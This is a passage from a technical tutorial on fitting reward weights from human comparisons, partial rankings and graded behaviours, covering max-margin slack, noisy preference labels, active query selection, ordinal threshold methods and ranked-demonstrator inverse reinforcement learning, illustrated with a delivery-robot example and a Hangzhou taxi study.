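Comparisons can also be wrong without causing any slack. Akrour and colleagues expect an expert's preferences to contain errors, but they assume that some weights will still satisfy every comparison, because their problems have many more features than comparisons. This assumption is reasonable for finding a solution, but it makes slack a poor check for errors. If no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, some weights will satisfy every comparison even if we reverse half of them at random. Their agent also asks the expert to compare each new trajectory only with the best one so far, so a mistaken answer can never complete a cycle.

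In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning the preference data used to train language models. One of them resembles a search for large slack. It trains eight reward models on the data, averages their scores, and flags the comparisons in which the preferred response has the smallest lead, including any in which it scores lower. Yeh and Li then trained a language model on the cleaned data and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

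Removing the flagged comparisons gave a higher average score than leaving the data unchanged on three of four data sets, although one of these gains was tiny (6.53 against 6.51). Reversing them lowered the score on three data sets and made almost no difference on the fourth. These results overstate how well both treatments work, because Yeh and Li tried flagging 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the data and reported the best outcome.

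Another method gave the highest average score on all four data sets. It removes any comparison that contradicts the majority vote of six reward models trained elsewhere. This result is consistent with the robot example, where a wrong answer had already distorted the weights we used to look for wrong answers. Reward models trained elsewhere avoid that problem because they were not fitted to those answers.

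Yeh and Li also explain why removing flagged comparisons usually works better than reversing them. They read 50 of the comparisons that the vote had flagged in one data set, and many came from vague or empty requests to which neither response was much good. Reversing the label on such a comparison does not make it informative, and some of the flagged labels were already right. There is no list of the truly wrong labels in these data sets, so Yeh and Li could measure whether cleaning helped but not how many errors it caught.

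### Where to attach the slack

Castro and colleagues assign slack variables to behaviours rather than to comparisons. Each behaviour has one for each boundary between its rank and a neighbouring rank, so it has at most two. Fifty behaviours therefore need at most 100 slack variables, whereas comparing every pair would need 1,225.

The choice affects which mistakes are easy to see. Suppose someone puts a terrible run among the best of the 50. With one slack per comparison, the mistake is spread over as many as 49 comparisons, and we have to add up the slack for each run to find the misplaced one. With one slack per behaviour, the mistake tends to show up as a single large slack. But only slack per comparison can record an error specific to one pair of correctly placed runs, like the owner's C ≻ A.

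A third option is to use a single slack variable for the whole problem. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this for maximum margin planning, which generalises Abbeel and Ng's method of comparing an expert's policy with a list of alternatives. The required margin grows with the difference between the alternative and the expert's policy. Because all the constraints share one slack variable, the objective penalises only the largest shortfall.

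Sharing one slack variable works badly when comparisons form a cycle. The leads in the robot's cycle always add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is negative and the shared slack exceeds 1. Setting both weights to zero reduces the slack to exactly 1, and this is the solution for every K. Maximum margin planning avoids this problem because the same expert is on the preferred side of every constraint, so no cycle can form.

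### What a large slack can mean

Answers can conflict without forming a cycle. Suppose the owner adds a fourth comparison to the original three, between two new runs. Run E has four parcels and two near-collisions, run F has three parcels and one near-collision, and the owner answers E ≻ F. The difference vector is (1, 1), the opposite of the one for A ≻ B. The two vectors add up to zero, so by the same reasoning as for cycles, the slacks of these two comparisons must total at least 2. For any K of 1.25 or more, the fitted weights are (1, −1), and each comparison in the pair has a slack of 1.

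The owner may have pressed the wrong button, someone else who cares more about deliveries may have compared E and F, or run F may have gone through a flower bed, which no feature records. The difference vectors, weights and slack are identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the answer was a slip, it should be deleted. If two people disagree, someone has to decide whose preferences should count. If the flower bed is the cause, we need a third feature. The difference vector for E ≻ F is then (1, 1, −1), and with K of 10 or more the weights (2, −3, −2) satisfy every comparison without slack. In this case, deleting E ≻ F would have removed the only evidence that the owner minds about the flower bed.

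Simple mistakes may be the least common of these causes, at least when people compare the responses of language models. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the reasons for low agreement in a sample of comparisons from a widely used data set. They traced only 2 per cent of these cases to clear mislabelling. People applied different thresholds in 37 per cent, used different criteria in 29 per cent, and faced a highly subjective question in 28 per cent. Judgements about robot runs may depend less on taste, so the proportions could well differ for them.

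Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found a similar pattern in two other data sets. People disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. Differences in taste or in how they read the request played a part in more than three quarters of these disagreements. Standard reward models gave the chosen response about as large a lead in the disputed pairs as in the pairs people agreed on. Slack depends only on that lead, so it would not have singled out the disputed pairs either.

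Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested a method for detecting missing features on a robot arm. In their main example, a person keeps pushing the arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. The method estimates the weights together with how well any weights can explain the person's behaviour. If even the best weights explain it poorly, a feature is probably missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when there are many features to fit. Each correction may then be explained by different weights, and only a larger and more varied set of corrections reveals that no weights explain them all.

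Asking more questions can also help separate the causes of slack. A person who made a mistake will probably answer differently when asked again. If two people want different things, their answers should need much less slack when we fit each person's separately. If a feature is missing, a person will tend to give the same answer again, and the recordings with the most slack may have something visible in common, such as tyre tracks through a flower bed.

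## How does a partial ranking differ from a complete one?

The robot's owner could rank four runs completely because they make only six pairs. A hundred runs make 4,950 pairs, and an owner who compares a few dozen of those pairs leaves most of the others unordered. The max-margin problem needs no change to accept such data, since it takes any list of difference vectors. But the resulting weights give every run a score, so they also rank the pairs that the owner never ordered.

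### Kinds of order

A complete ranking, or total order, ranks one behaviour above the other in every pair. Either someone compared the two directly, or their order follows by transitivity, as A ≻ C follows from A ≻ B and B ≻ C. An order with ties also covers every pair, but ranks some behaviours as equally good, as in A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D, where ~ means "exactly as good as". A partial order is transitive and free of cycles but leaves the relation between some pairs unspecified. A common example is the top-k list, which orders the k best behaviours and puts all the others below them in no particular order.

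The comparisons in a partial ranking may not connect all the runs. If the owner has said only that A ≻ B and C ≻ D, no chain of comparisons links A or B to C or D, and six complete rankings agree with these two answers. Bianconi, in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, calls such rankings by their standard name, linear extensions. Given the runs' feature totals, no weights can produce one of the six, A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B. Run A can beat C only if parcels earn reward, and D can beat B only if near-collisions do, but if both earn reward then B beats A, which contradicts the owner's first answer. Only 12 of the 24 conceivable orders of the four runs can come from any weights.

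The table shows how the kind of order affects the fit. As before, p is the penalty for a near-collision, measured in parcels.

| The owner's answers | Penalties that fit | Max-margin weights |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D (complete ranking) | p between 1 and 2 | (2, −3) |
| A ≻ B, then C and D in no order (top-2 list) | p between 1 and 2 | (2, −3) |
| A ≻ B ~ C ≻ D (order with a tie) | p = 2 | (1, −2) |
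| A ≻ B, A ≻ C, C ≻ D (partial order) | p above 1 | (1, −2) |
| A ≻ B, C ≻ D (unconnected pairs) | p above 1 if parcels earn reward, which the answers leave open | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The last row is the earlier case with B ≻ C deleted, and its weights penalise deliveries. Constraining the parcel weight to be non-negative does not help much, because the weights become (0, −1) and the robot gains nothing by delivering.

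Adding the answer A ≻ C fixes this. Its difference vector is (1, 0), so it requires w₁ ≥ 1. Since A ≻ B requires w₂ ≤ −1 − w₁, the shortest solution is (1, −2). The four runs now score 2, 1, 1 and −3.

Runs B and C have the same score, although nobody called them equal. This happens because the solver makes the weight vector as short as it can, which puts both runs exactly 1 below A. A ranking that explicitly ties B and C gives the same weights, so you can't tell from the weights alone whether the owner judged the two runs equal or never compared them.

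Runs B and D are also uncompared, but their feature totals determine their order. Transitivity does not, because the owner's only comparison involving B places it below A. A ≻ C shows that parcels have a positive weight, and A ≻ B then shows that near-collisions must have a negative one. B and D both deliver three parcels, but D has two more near-collisions, so every weight vector consistent with the owner's comparisons ranks B above D. This leaves B and C as the only pair whose order is undetermined.

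### Uncompared, tied or incomparable?

An uncompared pair adds no constraint. Entering it as w·d = 0 is a mistake, because that treats the two behaviours as having equal reward when their order is unknown. In the partial order above, doing this for B and C would narrow the penalty from anything above 1 to exactly 2.

Taken literally, a tie justifies the equation w·d = 0. This tells us more than a preference does, because it puts the weights on a line rather than only on one side of it. But people rarely mean a tie so literally. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) interprets a neutral answer as a sign that the two rewards are about equal. In a max-margin problem, we can express this as −t ≤ w·d ≤ t, where the tolerance t is smaller than the margin of 1 that a preference requires.

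Bıyık also lets people answer with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one trajectory to a strong preference for the other. In his model without noise, any position between the two ends determines the difference in score, up to a constant that is the same for all of that person's answers. If people use the slider consistently, it therefore provides information about the size of score differences that a plain ranking lacks.

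Third, the judge may have considered both behaviours and decided that neither is better, but that they are not equal either. Bianconi calls such a pair incomparable and gives several reasons for it. The behaviours may be good in conflicting ways, or they may have faced different problems, like two chess games that start from different positions.

A small improvement can help tell a tie from incomparability. Suppose the owner won't choose between B and C. We show them a run just like C but slightly faster. If B and C are exactly equal, the faster run must beat B. If the owner still won't choose, B and C may be incomparable. The test is imperfect because an owner who ignores small differences would also refuse to choose.

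No choice of weights can express incomparability, because scores rank every pair of behaviours, either as tied or with one above the other. *ECML/PKDD-2010 Tutorial on Preference Learning* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2010) makes the same point about utility functions in general. We can leave an incomparable pair out of the fit, as Bianconi notes earlier work did, but the fitted weights will still rank it.

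### Rewards with more than one score

One alternative is a lexicographic order, which works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A very cautious owner might always prefer the run with fewer near-collisions and use parcels only to break ties. In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) developed a method that infers several reward functions and their order of priority from comparisons. They had medical decisions in mind, such as weighing a cancer treatment's effect against its side effects.

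Ordinary weights can often reproduce this priority. If no run delivers more than ten parcels, penalising each near-collision by more than the value of ten parcels gives the cautious owner's order, because no possible number of deliveries can make up for a near-collision. But no finite weight is large enough if the top-priority feature can differ between runs by arbitrarily small amounts, as a distance can.

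The restriction also makes a lexicographic order easier to learn. Four yes-or-no attributes can describe 16 objects. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier count about 20 trillion possible rankings of these objects, of which only 384 are lexicographic.

A strict lexicographic order ranks every pair, so it can represent a refusal to trade one feature for another, but not incomparability. Hüyük and colleagues relax it by treating small differences as no difference, which can produce cycles. Suppose the owner ignores a difference of one near-collision and compares parcels instead. Run B then beats C. Run E from the previous section, with four parcels and two near-collisions, beats B. But C beats E, because a difference of two near-collisions is too large to ignore. A soft-margin fit would treat one of these answers as an error, although the owner applied the same rule each time.

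The other alternative is to keep several scores and call one behaviour better only if no score puts it lower and at least one puts it higher. Take one score with a penalty of 1.5 parcels and another with a penalty of 3:

| Run | Score at p = 1.5 | Score at p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1.5 | −6 |

The two scores rank B and C differently but rank every other pair the same way. Together they represent an owner who ranks A first and D last and considers B and C incomparable.

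Bianconi studies how to learn such scores from people who can answer "incomparable", which makes the problem considerably harder. Deciding whether a given number of scores is enough to represent a partial order is NP-hard when that number is three or more. He also proves that any probabilistic model of the judge that meets his conditions leads, in general, to a non-convex fitting problem, in which a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The max-margin problem is convex, so it avoids this. Training also produces a set of policies instead of a single best one. None of them beats another on every score, so the owner must still choose between safer driving and more deliveries.

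### Do implied comparisons count?

A complete ranking of n behaviours contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the n − 1 comparisons between neighbours imply all the rest. For 100 behaviours, 99 comparisons therefore determine the order of all 4,950 pairs. Finding the ranking takes more comparisons, because nobody knows in advance which behaviours are neighbours. Standard sorting methods need roughly n log₂ n comparisons, or about 660 for 100 behaviours.

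With hard margins, the implied pairs add no new conditions, so the robot's weights are (2, −3) whether we use three comparisons or all six.

With slack, the implied pairs do affect the weights, because each one adds its own penalty. At K = 0.5, the three neighbouring comparisons alone give weights of (0.19, −0.46), which put C ahead of B. All six pairs at the same K give weights of (0.54, −0.69), which rank the runs in the owner's order.

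The owner has told us nothing new, so this is not a benefit of more data. The three neighbouring comparisons alone give exactly the same weights if we raise K to 1. The difference vector of A ≻ C is the sum of those for A ≻ B and B ≻ C, so while A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C all fall short of the margin, adding A ≻ C has the same effect as doubling the penalty on the other two.

If we add a penalty for every implied pair in a long ranking, a judgement in the middle has far more influence than one at either end. In a ranking of 50 behaviours, 625 of the 1,225 pairs depend on the comparison between places 25 and 26, while only 49 depend on the one between first and second place. This may be what we want if putting a very good behaviour below a very bad one should be penalised more than swapping two neighbours. Otherwise it is simpler to fit only the comparisons that the person made, and to set any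 unequal penalties deliberately.

Conflicting answers are a stronger reason for caution about adding implied pairs. From the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, transitivity implies that each of the three runs is better than each of the others. Adding all these pairs would hide the one mistaken answer among contradictions that we introduced. The owner's direct answer comparing A with C does add information, even when the existing comparisons already imply it, because the owner could have answered the other way.

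### How much does a ranking leave open?

Each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a line through the origin, or of a plane when there are more features. The consistent weights are those that survive every cut. With two features they form a wedge, and we can measure its size as a share of all directions:

| The owner's answers | Share of directions left |
|---|---|
| A ≻ B and C ≻ D | 47% |
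| A is the best of the four | 12.5% |
| Complete ranking | 5% |

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove a general result about the last two rows. A complete ranking of all the policies under consideration never leaves more ambiguity about the reward than knowing which policy is best, where ambiguity is the volume of the set of consistent weights whose length is at most 1. Knowing the best policy means knowing that it is at least as good as each of the others. A complete ranking contains all of those comparisons plus some more, which can only shrink the set.

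The guarantee does not extend to partial rankings. The comparisons A ≻ B and C ≻ D leave almost four times as many possible directions for the reward weights as knowing that A is best. A person with time for only a few comparisons may do better to pick the best behaviour than to judge separate pairs.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also estimate how quickly random comparisons reduce the ambiguity. To remove x per cent of the wrong weights, they find that this number of comparisons is enough:

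k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

Four comparisons would rule out over 90 per cent of the wrong candidate weight vectors, and seven would rule out over 99 per cent. The derivation assumes that the true reward is linear, the weights are bounded, and the number of candidates is finite. It also assumes that the comparisons are correct and drawn at random from a large collection, that each one rules out about half of the remaining candidates, and that the wrong candidates are spread evenly, so each is equally easy to rule out.

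That last assumption makes the formula overstate how quickly comparisons narrow down the weights. Weights close to the true ones rank nearly every pair the same way, so a random comparison seldom rules them out. With two features and difference vectors that point in random directions, k comparisons leave on average 1/(k + 1) of all directions, whereas the formula predicts 1/2ᵏ. On average, seven comparisons then remove 87.5 per cent of directions, and removing 99 per cent takes 99.

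More features make the formula more plausible for the first few answers, because k cuts can divide the weights into 2ᵏ regions only while k is no larger than the number of features. Beyond that point, the number of regions grows much more slowly. Brown, Goo and Niekum say that sampling random comparisons under the true reward is infeasible in practice, and their method generates its rankings automatically by adding noise to a copied policy.

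Finding the complete ranking takes far more random comparisons than ruling out most of the possible weights. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) show in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* that we need almost all the pairs if we choose them at random. The robot's complete ranking depends on two comparisons, A ≻ B and B ≻ C, and a random choice of three of the six pairs has only a one in five chance of including both. With 100 behaviours and two features, we need about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs, chosen at random, for an even chance of finding the complete ranking.

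The owner's complete ranking does not determine where a new run belongs, and it can also fail to determine which of two policies is better, even when both produce only the recorded runs. Suppose one policy produces run A 90 per cent of the time and run D 10 per cent of the time, while a second policy always produces run B. The first policy's expected score is 2.1 − 0.3p and the second's is 3 − p, so the first is better only if p is above about 1.29. The owner's complete ranking allows values of p on either side of that threshold.

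### Which pair should we ask about next?

Many random comparisons are redundant. We can skip them with the sign test described earlier, asking about a pair only if the lowest and highest values of w·d among the consistent weights have different signs.

When several pairs pass this test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose the one with the widest gap between the lowest and highest values. Suppose the robot's owner has answered only A ≻ B and C ≻ D. With the same limits as in the earlier linear program (a lead of at least 0.05, and absolute weights that add up to at most 1), all four remaining pairs pass:

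| Pair | Lowest w·d | Highest w·d | Gap | Directions on the smaller side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | −1.00 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 27% |
| B and D | −0.78 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 20% |
| B and C | −2.00 | 0.43 | 2.43 | 11% |
| A and D | −0.56 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 9% |

The rule picks A and D, which is a poor question here because the owner will say that A is better, and that answer rules out only 9 per cent of the remaining directions. The gap is wide mainly because the feature totals of A and D are far apart. If we divide each gap by the length of the difference vector, the pair A and C comes first. This pair also splits the directions most evenly, and the owner's answer, A ≻ C, removes 73 per cent of them and shows that parcels earn reward.

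Jamieson and Nowak use the same test to build a complete ranking. Their method takes the behaviours in random order and compares each new one with the earlier ones, but asks a person only when the previous answers and the behaviours' positions in feature space do not already determine the result. If the answers are correct, the average number of questions is at most a constant times d log n, where d is the number of features and n the number of behaviours. In simulations with 100 behaviours and up to 100 features, the method never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions. This bound on the number of questions holds only on average, and some arrangements of the behaviours require at least n − 1 questions even with two features.

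Both approaches assume that people answer correctly. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* assumes that preferences depend on distance from an ideal point, but linear scores are a special case of this model.

When people make mistakes, we need a model of how likely each answer is under each set of weights. Volume removal, a popular way to choose questions with such a model, picks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidate weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that asking someone to compare two identical trajectories is optimal by this standard. Every set of weights gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate, and we learn nothing about which weights are right.

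In practice the search usually stops at a different question, which can still be very hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Using volume removal, the robot would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could see.

They recommend choosing the question with the largest information gain:

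gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is how unsure the person would be if their weights were w. For identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. We gain a full bit from a question if it splits the candidate weights in half and the person is certain of the answer either way. If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero, and both methods would choose the question that splits the weights most evenly, which for the robot is A against C.

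*Asking Easy Questions* also offers a rule for when to stop asking questions. We subtract a penalty, such as the time a question takes to answer, from that question's gain, and stop when the result is negative for every remaining question.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two methods with simulated users in four environments and with people in three, including one with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in every case, and there were fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions.

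Asking only informative questions makes mistakes harder to find. If the owner wrongly says that C beats A, the sign test marks that pair as settled and we never ask about it again. The answers also can't form a cycle that would reveal the mistake, because we skip every pair whose order is already implied by earlier answers, so no new answer can contradict them. Repeating a few questions, or asking some whose answers we think we know, is therefore worthwhile.

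Repeating a question may not be enough, because a person may make the same mistake twice. To decide between two behaviours i and j, Jamieson and Nowak instead compare both with several others that may lie between them and take a vote. They tested this on 100 sounds that people had judged for similarity, with each sound placed on a two-dimensional map. The method used 14.5 per cent of the comparisons and got 31 per cent of the pairs wrong, against 23 per cent for the map itself. The map was built from the same similarity judgements, which gave the method an advantage that a robot's owner starting with no answers would not have.

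## How are behaviours sorted into grades used to fit weights?

Someone with a hundred recorded runs to judge may prefer to watch each one once and grade it good, fair or bad. These grades form a partial ranking in which every good run ranks above every fair one, and every fair run ranks above every bad one. Two runs with the same grade are left uncompared, which is different from a tie, where they would be judged equally good.

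Suppose the delivery robot's owner grades A and B good, C fair and D bad. A ≻ C implies that parcels earn reward, so we can set the parcel weight to 1 and write p for the near-collision penalty again. B ≻ C then requires p < 2, and C ≻ D requires p > 2/3. Comparing A and B with D does not narrow this range. The complete ranking required p to be between 1 and 2, whereas the grades also allow values between 2/3 and 1, for which B outscores A. The grades leave about 8 per cent of all directions for the weights, compared with 5 per cent for the complete ranking.

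Grading orders many pairs of runs with few judgements. If an owner sorts 100 runs into three grades of nearly equal size, those 100 judgements order 3,333 of the 4,950 pairs. Sorting the same runs completely takes about 660 comparisons. The saving depends on the owner using "fair" to mean the same thing on the last recording as on the first.

If we turn the grades into difference vectors and solve the max-margin problem as before, the weights are (1, −1). Runs A and B score 2, C scores 1 and D scores 0. The penalty for each near-collision is now one parcel instead of the 1.5 from the complete ranking, which changes what the robot would aim for. The earlier run with six parcels and three near-collisions now scores 3, which puts it above A, whereas the weights from the complete ranking put it below A.

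### Placing boundaries between the grades

Another way to fit grades is to place boundaries on the scale of scores, so that each grade occupies its own interval. Shashua and Levin (2002), in *Ranking with Large Margin Principle*, give two versions of this threshold method. Their fixed-margin version has one boundary, b_r, between grade r and the next grade up:

minimise ½‖w‖² + K × (total slack)

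subject to w·μ ≤ b_r − 1 + ξ for every behaviour in grade r

and w·μ ≥ b_r + 1 − ξ for every behaviour in grade r + 1

The solver chooses the boundaries and the weights together. Each behaviour has its own slack variable for each boundary next to its grade.

Without slack, this gives weights in the same proportions as the pairwise problem. A boundary with a margin of 1 on each side fits between two grades exactly when the lowest-scoring run in the upper grade scores at least 2 more than the highest-scoring run in the lower grade. For the robot, the weights are (2, −2), so A and B score 4, C scores 2 and D scores 0, with boundaries at 1 and 3.

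The owner can use the boundaries to predict the grade of a new run, which they couldn't do with only a list of comparisons. The run with six parcels and three near-collisions scores 6 here, so its predicted grade is "good". The boundaries are not part of the reward, so we can discard them before training the robot.

In the fixed-margin version the two closest grades determine the margin. The sum-of-margins version gives each gap its own width. It places two boundaries in the gap between grade r and the next, a_r at the bottom and b_r at the top, and adds up the widths:

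maximise Σ (b_r − a_r) − K × (total slack)

subject to w·μ ≤ a_r + ξ for every behaviour in grade r

w·μ ≥ b_r − ξ for every behaviour in grade r + 1

a_r ≤ b_r ≤ a_{r+1} and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The limit on the length of w is necessary because larger weights would widen every gap. The two versions disagree about the robot:

| Version | Weights | A | B | C | D | Penalty in parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
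| Fixed margin | (2, −2) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of margins, K of 1.4 or more | (0.45, −0.89) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −1.34 | 2 |

A high penalty for near-collisions pushes D far below C, which increases the total even though the gap between good and fair shrinks to zero, leaving B, a good run, level with C, a fair one. With K = 1, the weights become (0, −1), so parcels add no reward and B falls below C. This happens because the wider gap above D outweighs the slack. The fit can therefore widen the gap between grades that are easy to separate while failing to separate grades that are harder to tell apart.

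Both versions need 2l − l₁ − l_k margin constraints, where l is the total number of behaviours, l₁ is the number in the lowest grade and l_k is the number in the highest. The number of constraints is therefore always less than twice the number of behaviours. A thousand runs in five equal grades need 1,600 constraints, whereas comparing every pair of runs from different grades needs 400,000. For the robot's four runs, both methods need five constraints. Shashua and Levin tried to run the pairwise method of Herbrich and colleagues on a large set of film ratings and found it computationally intractable.

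The task on those ratings was to predict a person's ratings of new films from other people's ratings. The fixed-margin method was off by about 0.7 of a grade on average. PRank, an algorithm that adjusts its weights and boundaries after each example without maximising a margin, was off by about 1.25 grades.

They also sorted pictures of vehicles into small, medium and large. The threshold method misclassified 20 per cent of about 14,000 test pictures, against 25 per cent for a support vector machine that ignores the order of the classes. In the same test they report an average error of 0.216 for their method and 1.408 for PRank, but the comparison with PRank is suspect. Always answering "medium" is never wrong by more than 1, so PRank did worse than a constant guess and had probably failed to learn the task.

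### When the boundaries cross

In the fixed-margin version, the boundaries can cross when grades overlap and some behaviours need slack, because each boundary is fitted using only the two grades beside it and no constraint keeps the boundaries in order. Chu and Keerthi (2005) show this in *New Approaches to Support Vector Ordinal Regression*, where they fitted the final grades of 24 students, all B, C or D, from two earlier results. The boundary between D and C came out at 0.01 and the boundary between C and B at −0.15, which leaves no interval for a C.

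One remedy is to require b₁ ≤ b₂. In the student example, this stopped the boundaries from crossing but made them equal, which still left no range of scores for a C. The other remedy is to count every behaviour at every boundary. A bad run that scores among the good ones is then on the wrong side of two boundaries and needs slack at both. Chu and Keerthi prove that the boundaries can then always be put in the right order without an extra constraint. In the student example, they were −0.51 and 0.74.

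The second remedy makes the problem larger because it sets one constraint per behaviour at every boundary. But it suits grades better, because it penalises mistaking a bad run for a good one more than mistaking it for a fair one. It had the smallest average distance between predicted and true grade on seven of eight benchmark data sets.

Crossed boundaries do no direct harm when the goal is to fit reward weights, since training uses only w. However, they show that the fitted scores do not separate the middle grade from its neighbours, which may mean that the person graded inconsistently or that a feature is missing.

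### Learning from ranked experts

Castro and colleagues use the sum-of-margins method to fit reward weights. They sort demonstrators (people or policies of differing skill) into ranks such as expert, middling and poor.

The argument for including poor demonstrators is the proposition described at the start. An expert always takes the best of three options, however large the gap between the mediocre one and the terrible one, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about the size of that gap.

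Giving the mediocre and terrible options equal reward causes no problem while the best option is available. If the best option were blocked, though, the agent would have no reason to choose the mediocre option over the terrible one. We can prevent this by adding two non-experts, one that always takes the mediocre option and one that always takes the terrible one, and ranking the first above the second. The mediocre option must then have a higher reward than the terrible one.

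The proposition shows only that such a case exists. To show the effect in a larger problem, Castro and colleagues built a 16×16 grid in which even rows have a higher reward than odd rows, although the optimal policy does not reveal this. They gave every cell its own feature, so each of the 256 fitted weights is the reward of one cell. Their method received the optimal policy and three inferior ones. The best of the three inferior policies travelled right along even rows and avoided odd ones, the next did the reverse, and the worst followed odd rows to the left. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm received only the optimal policy.

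Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the ranked method recovered the preference for even rows. Castro and colleagues compared both methods' policies with the true optimum and found that their own had an advantage of at least 20 per cent, however many sampled trajectories they used to estimate the feature totals. They report similar results against maximum margin planning. The weights from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also varied more between attempts, because they depend on the random policy it starts from.

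The ranked method has a real advantage, but the comparison also gives it more information. Its inferior policies differ mainly in which rows they use, which the expert's behaviour does not reveal. The experiment therefore shows that ranks can convey such information when the demonstrators vary in the right way, but not how often ordinary demonstrators would vary that way.

### Taxi drivers in Hangzhou

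For the larger test, Castro and colleagues had a year of GPS records from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, logged about once a minute and showing each taxi's position and speed and whether it was carrying a passenger. They wanted to learn where an empty taxi should go. They took the weekdays of one month and ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger, assuming that a low share reflects a good strategy. From this ranking they chose ten taxis for each of three ranks.

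Each of the road network's 2,203 segments had a separate weight for each direction of travel. The resulting 4,406 weights were too many for the researchers' computers in 2011, so they split the city into separate areas with at most 130 features each, fitted the areas independently, and combined the results.

The fitted reward gave high value to places where people look for taxis, such as bus stations and hospitals. It also gave high value to the airport, although the best drivers did not go there especially often. Mountain roads and the city centre had low value. Traffic may explain the result for the city centre, and Castro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the most successful drivers also did not always seek out the areas with the highest demand.

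These are judgements of plausibility, because no driver followed the recommendations and no simulation measured whether doing so would reduce the time spent empty. The weights may also be poorly determined. Each area had 30 drivers and up to 130 features, so some weights would probably satisfy almost any assignment of the drivers to ranks, including a random one. Because the method fits each area separately and limits its weights to length 1, the weights don't show whether one area matters more than another, and the paper describes no step that puts them on a common scale.

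Castro and colleagues also set K to 1 in all their experiments. According to Shashua and Levin, the number of shortfalls in the sum-of-margins version is at most 2(k − 1)/K, where k is the number of grades. With three grades, the limit is four shortfalls, so the method can tolerate few misranked drivers while keeping its boundaries apart.

That mattered when they turned to the related task of learning good routes to a destination. Time without a passenger is a measurable sign of skill at finding passengers, but they had no comparable measure of navigation skill and kept ranking drivers wrongly. They report that removing the drivers with the largest slack "greatly improved" the output, but they give no figures and describe the results as preliminary.

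Castro explains in a preface that NIPS rejected the paper in 2011 and that he posted it in 2019, almost unchanged, after another researcher, Daniel Brown, wanted to cite the proposition. He writes that he would not send it out for review in its current form and would want to test it on more problems. He no longer has the code or the taxi data, so nobody can rerun the experiments. Readers can still verify the proposition, because its proof is a three-action example. In later theoretical work on the same setting, Poiani, Curti and colleagues study which rewards are compatible with several experts of differing skill, such as racing drivers who range from amateurs to professionals.

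### Asking people for grades

The taxi ranks came from a measurement, but more recent methods ask a person to grade each behaviour. In *Ordinal inverse reinforcement learning applied to robot learning with small data*, Colomé and Torras (2022) have a teacher watch a robot and choose one of a few levels, such as bad, medium and good. They fit a probability model to the grades, then use Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching with few trials, to choose the robot's next movement. This can be one whose grade would be informative or one predicted to do well. They tested the method in simulation and on a robot arm, and report that it learned the reward from small amounts of data.

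Rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a reward model on such grades. It scales each predicted return to lie between 0 and 1 and divides that range with boundaries that someone has to choose in advance. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the grade the person gave. That probability depends on where the predicted return lies relative to the boundaries, so the loss for a bad run is higher if its predicted return falls in the good range than if it falls in the fair range. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), which explores regression on the ratings as an additional approach, therefore overstates its objection that the loss ignores the order of the grades.

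A more serious problem is that the person's true reward can fail to minimise the loss even when every grade is correct, as Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) prove in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. This happens because the loss draws the returns of all runs in a grade towards the middle of that grade's interval, although the person never said that those runs were equally good. The max-margin threshold method doesn't have this problem, since a good run can lie any distance above its boundary without penalty.

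Their alternative, ranked return regression or R4, needs no boundaries. At each training step it draws one run from each grade, computes the returns under the current reward, and ranks the runs by return. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the grades. Suppose it draws A, C and D, with bad, fair and good numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the current weights are 1 and −0.5. The returns are 2, 1 and 1.5, so the predicted ranks are 2, 0 and 1, while the grades are 2, 1 and 0:

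loss = (0² + 1² + 1²) / 3 = 2/3

Ranks change in jumps, so a small change in the weights usually leaves them unchanged and gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which vary smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the exact ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while heavily smoothed ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

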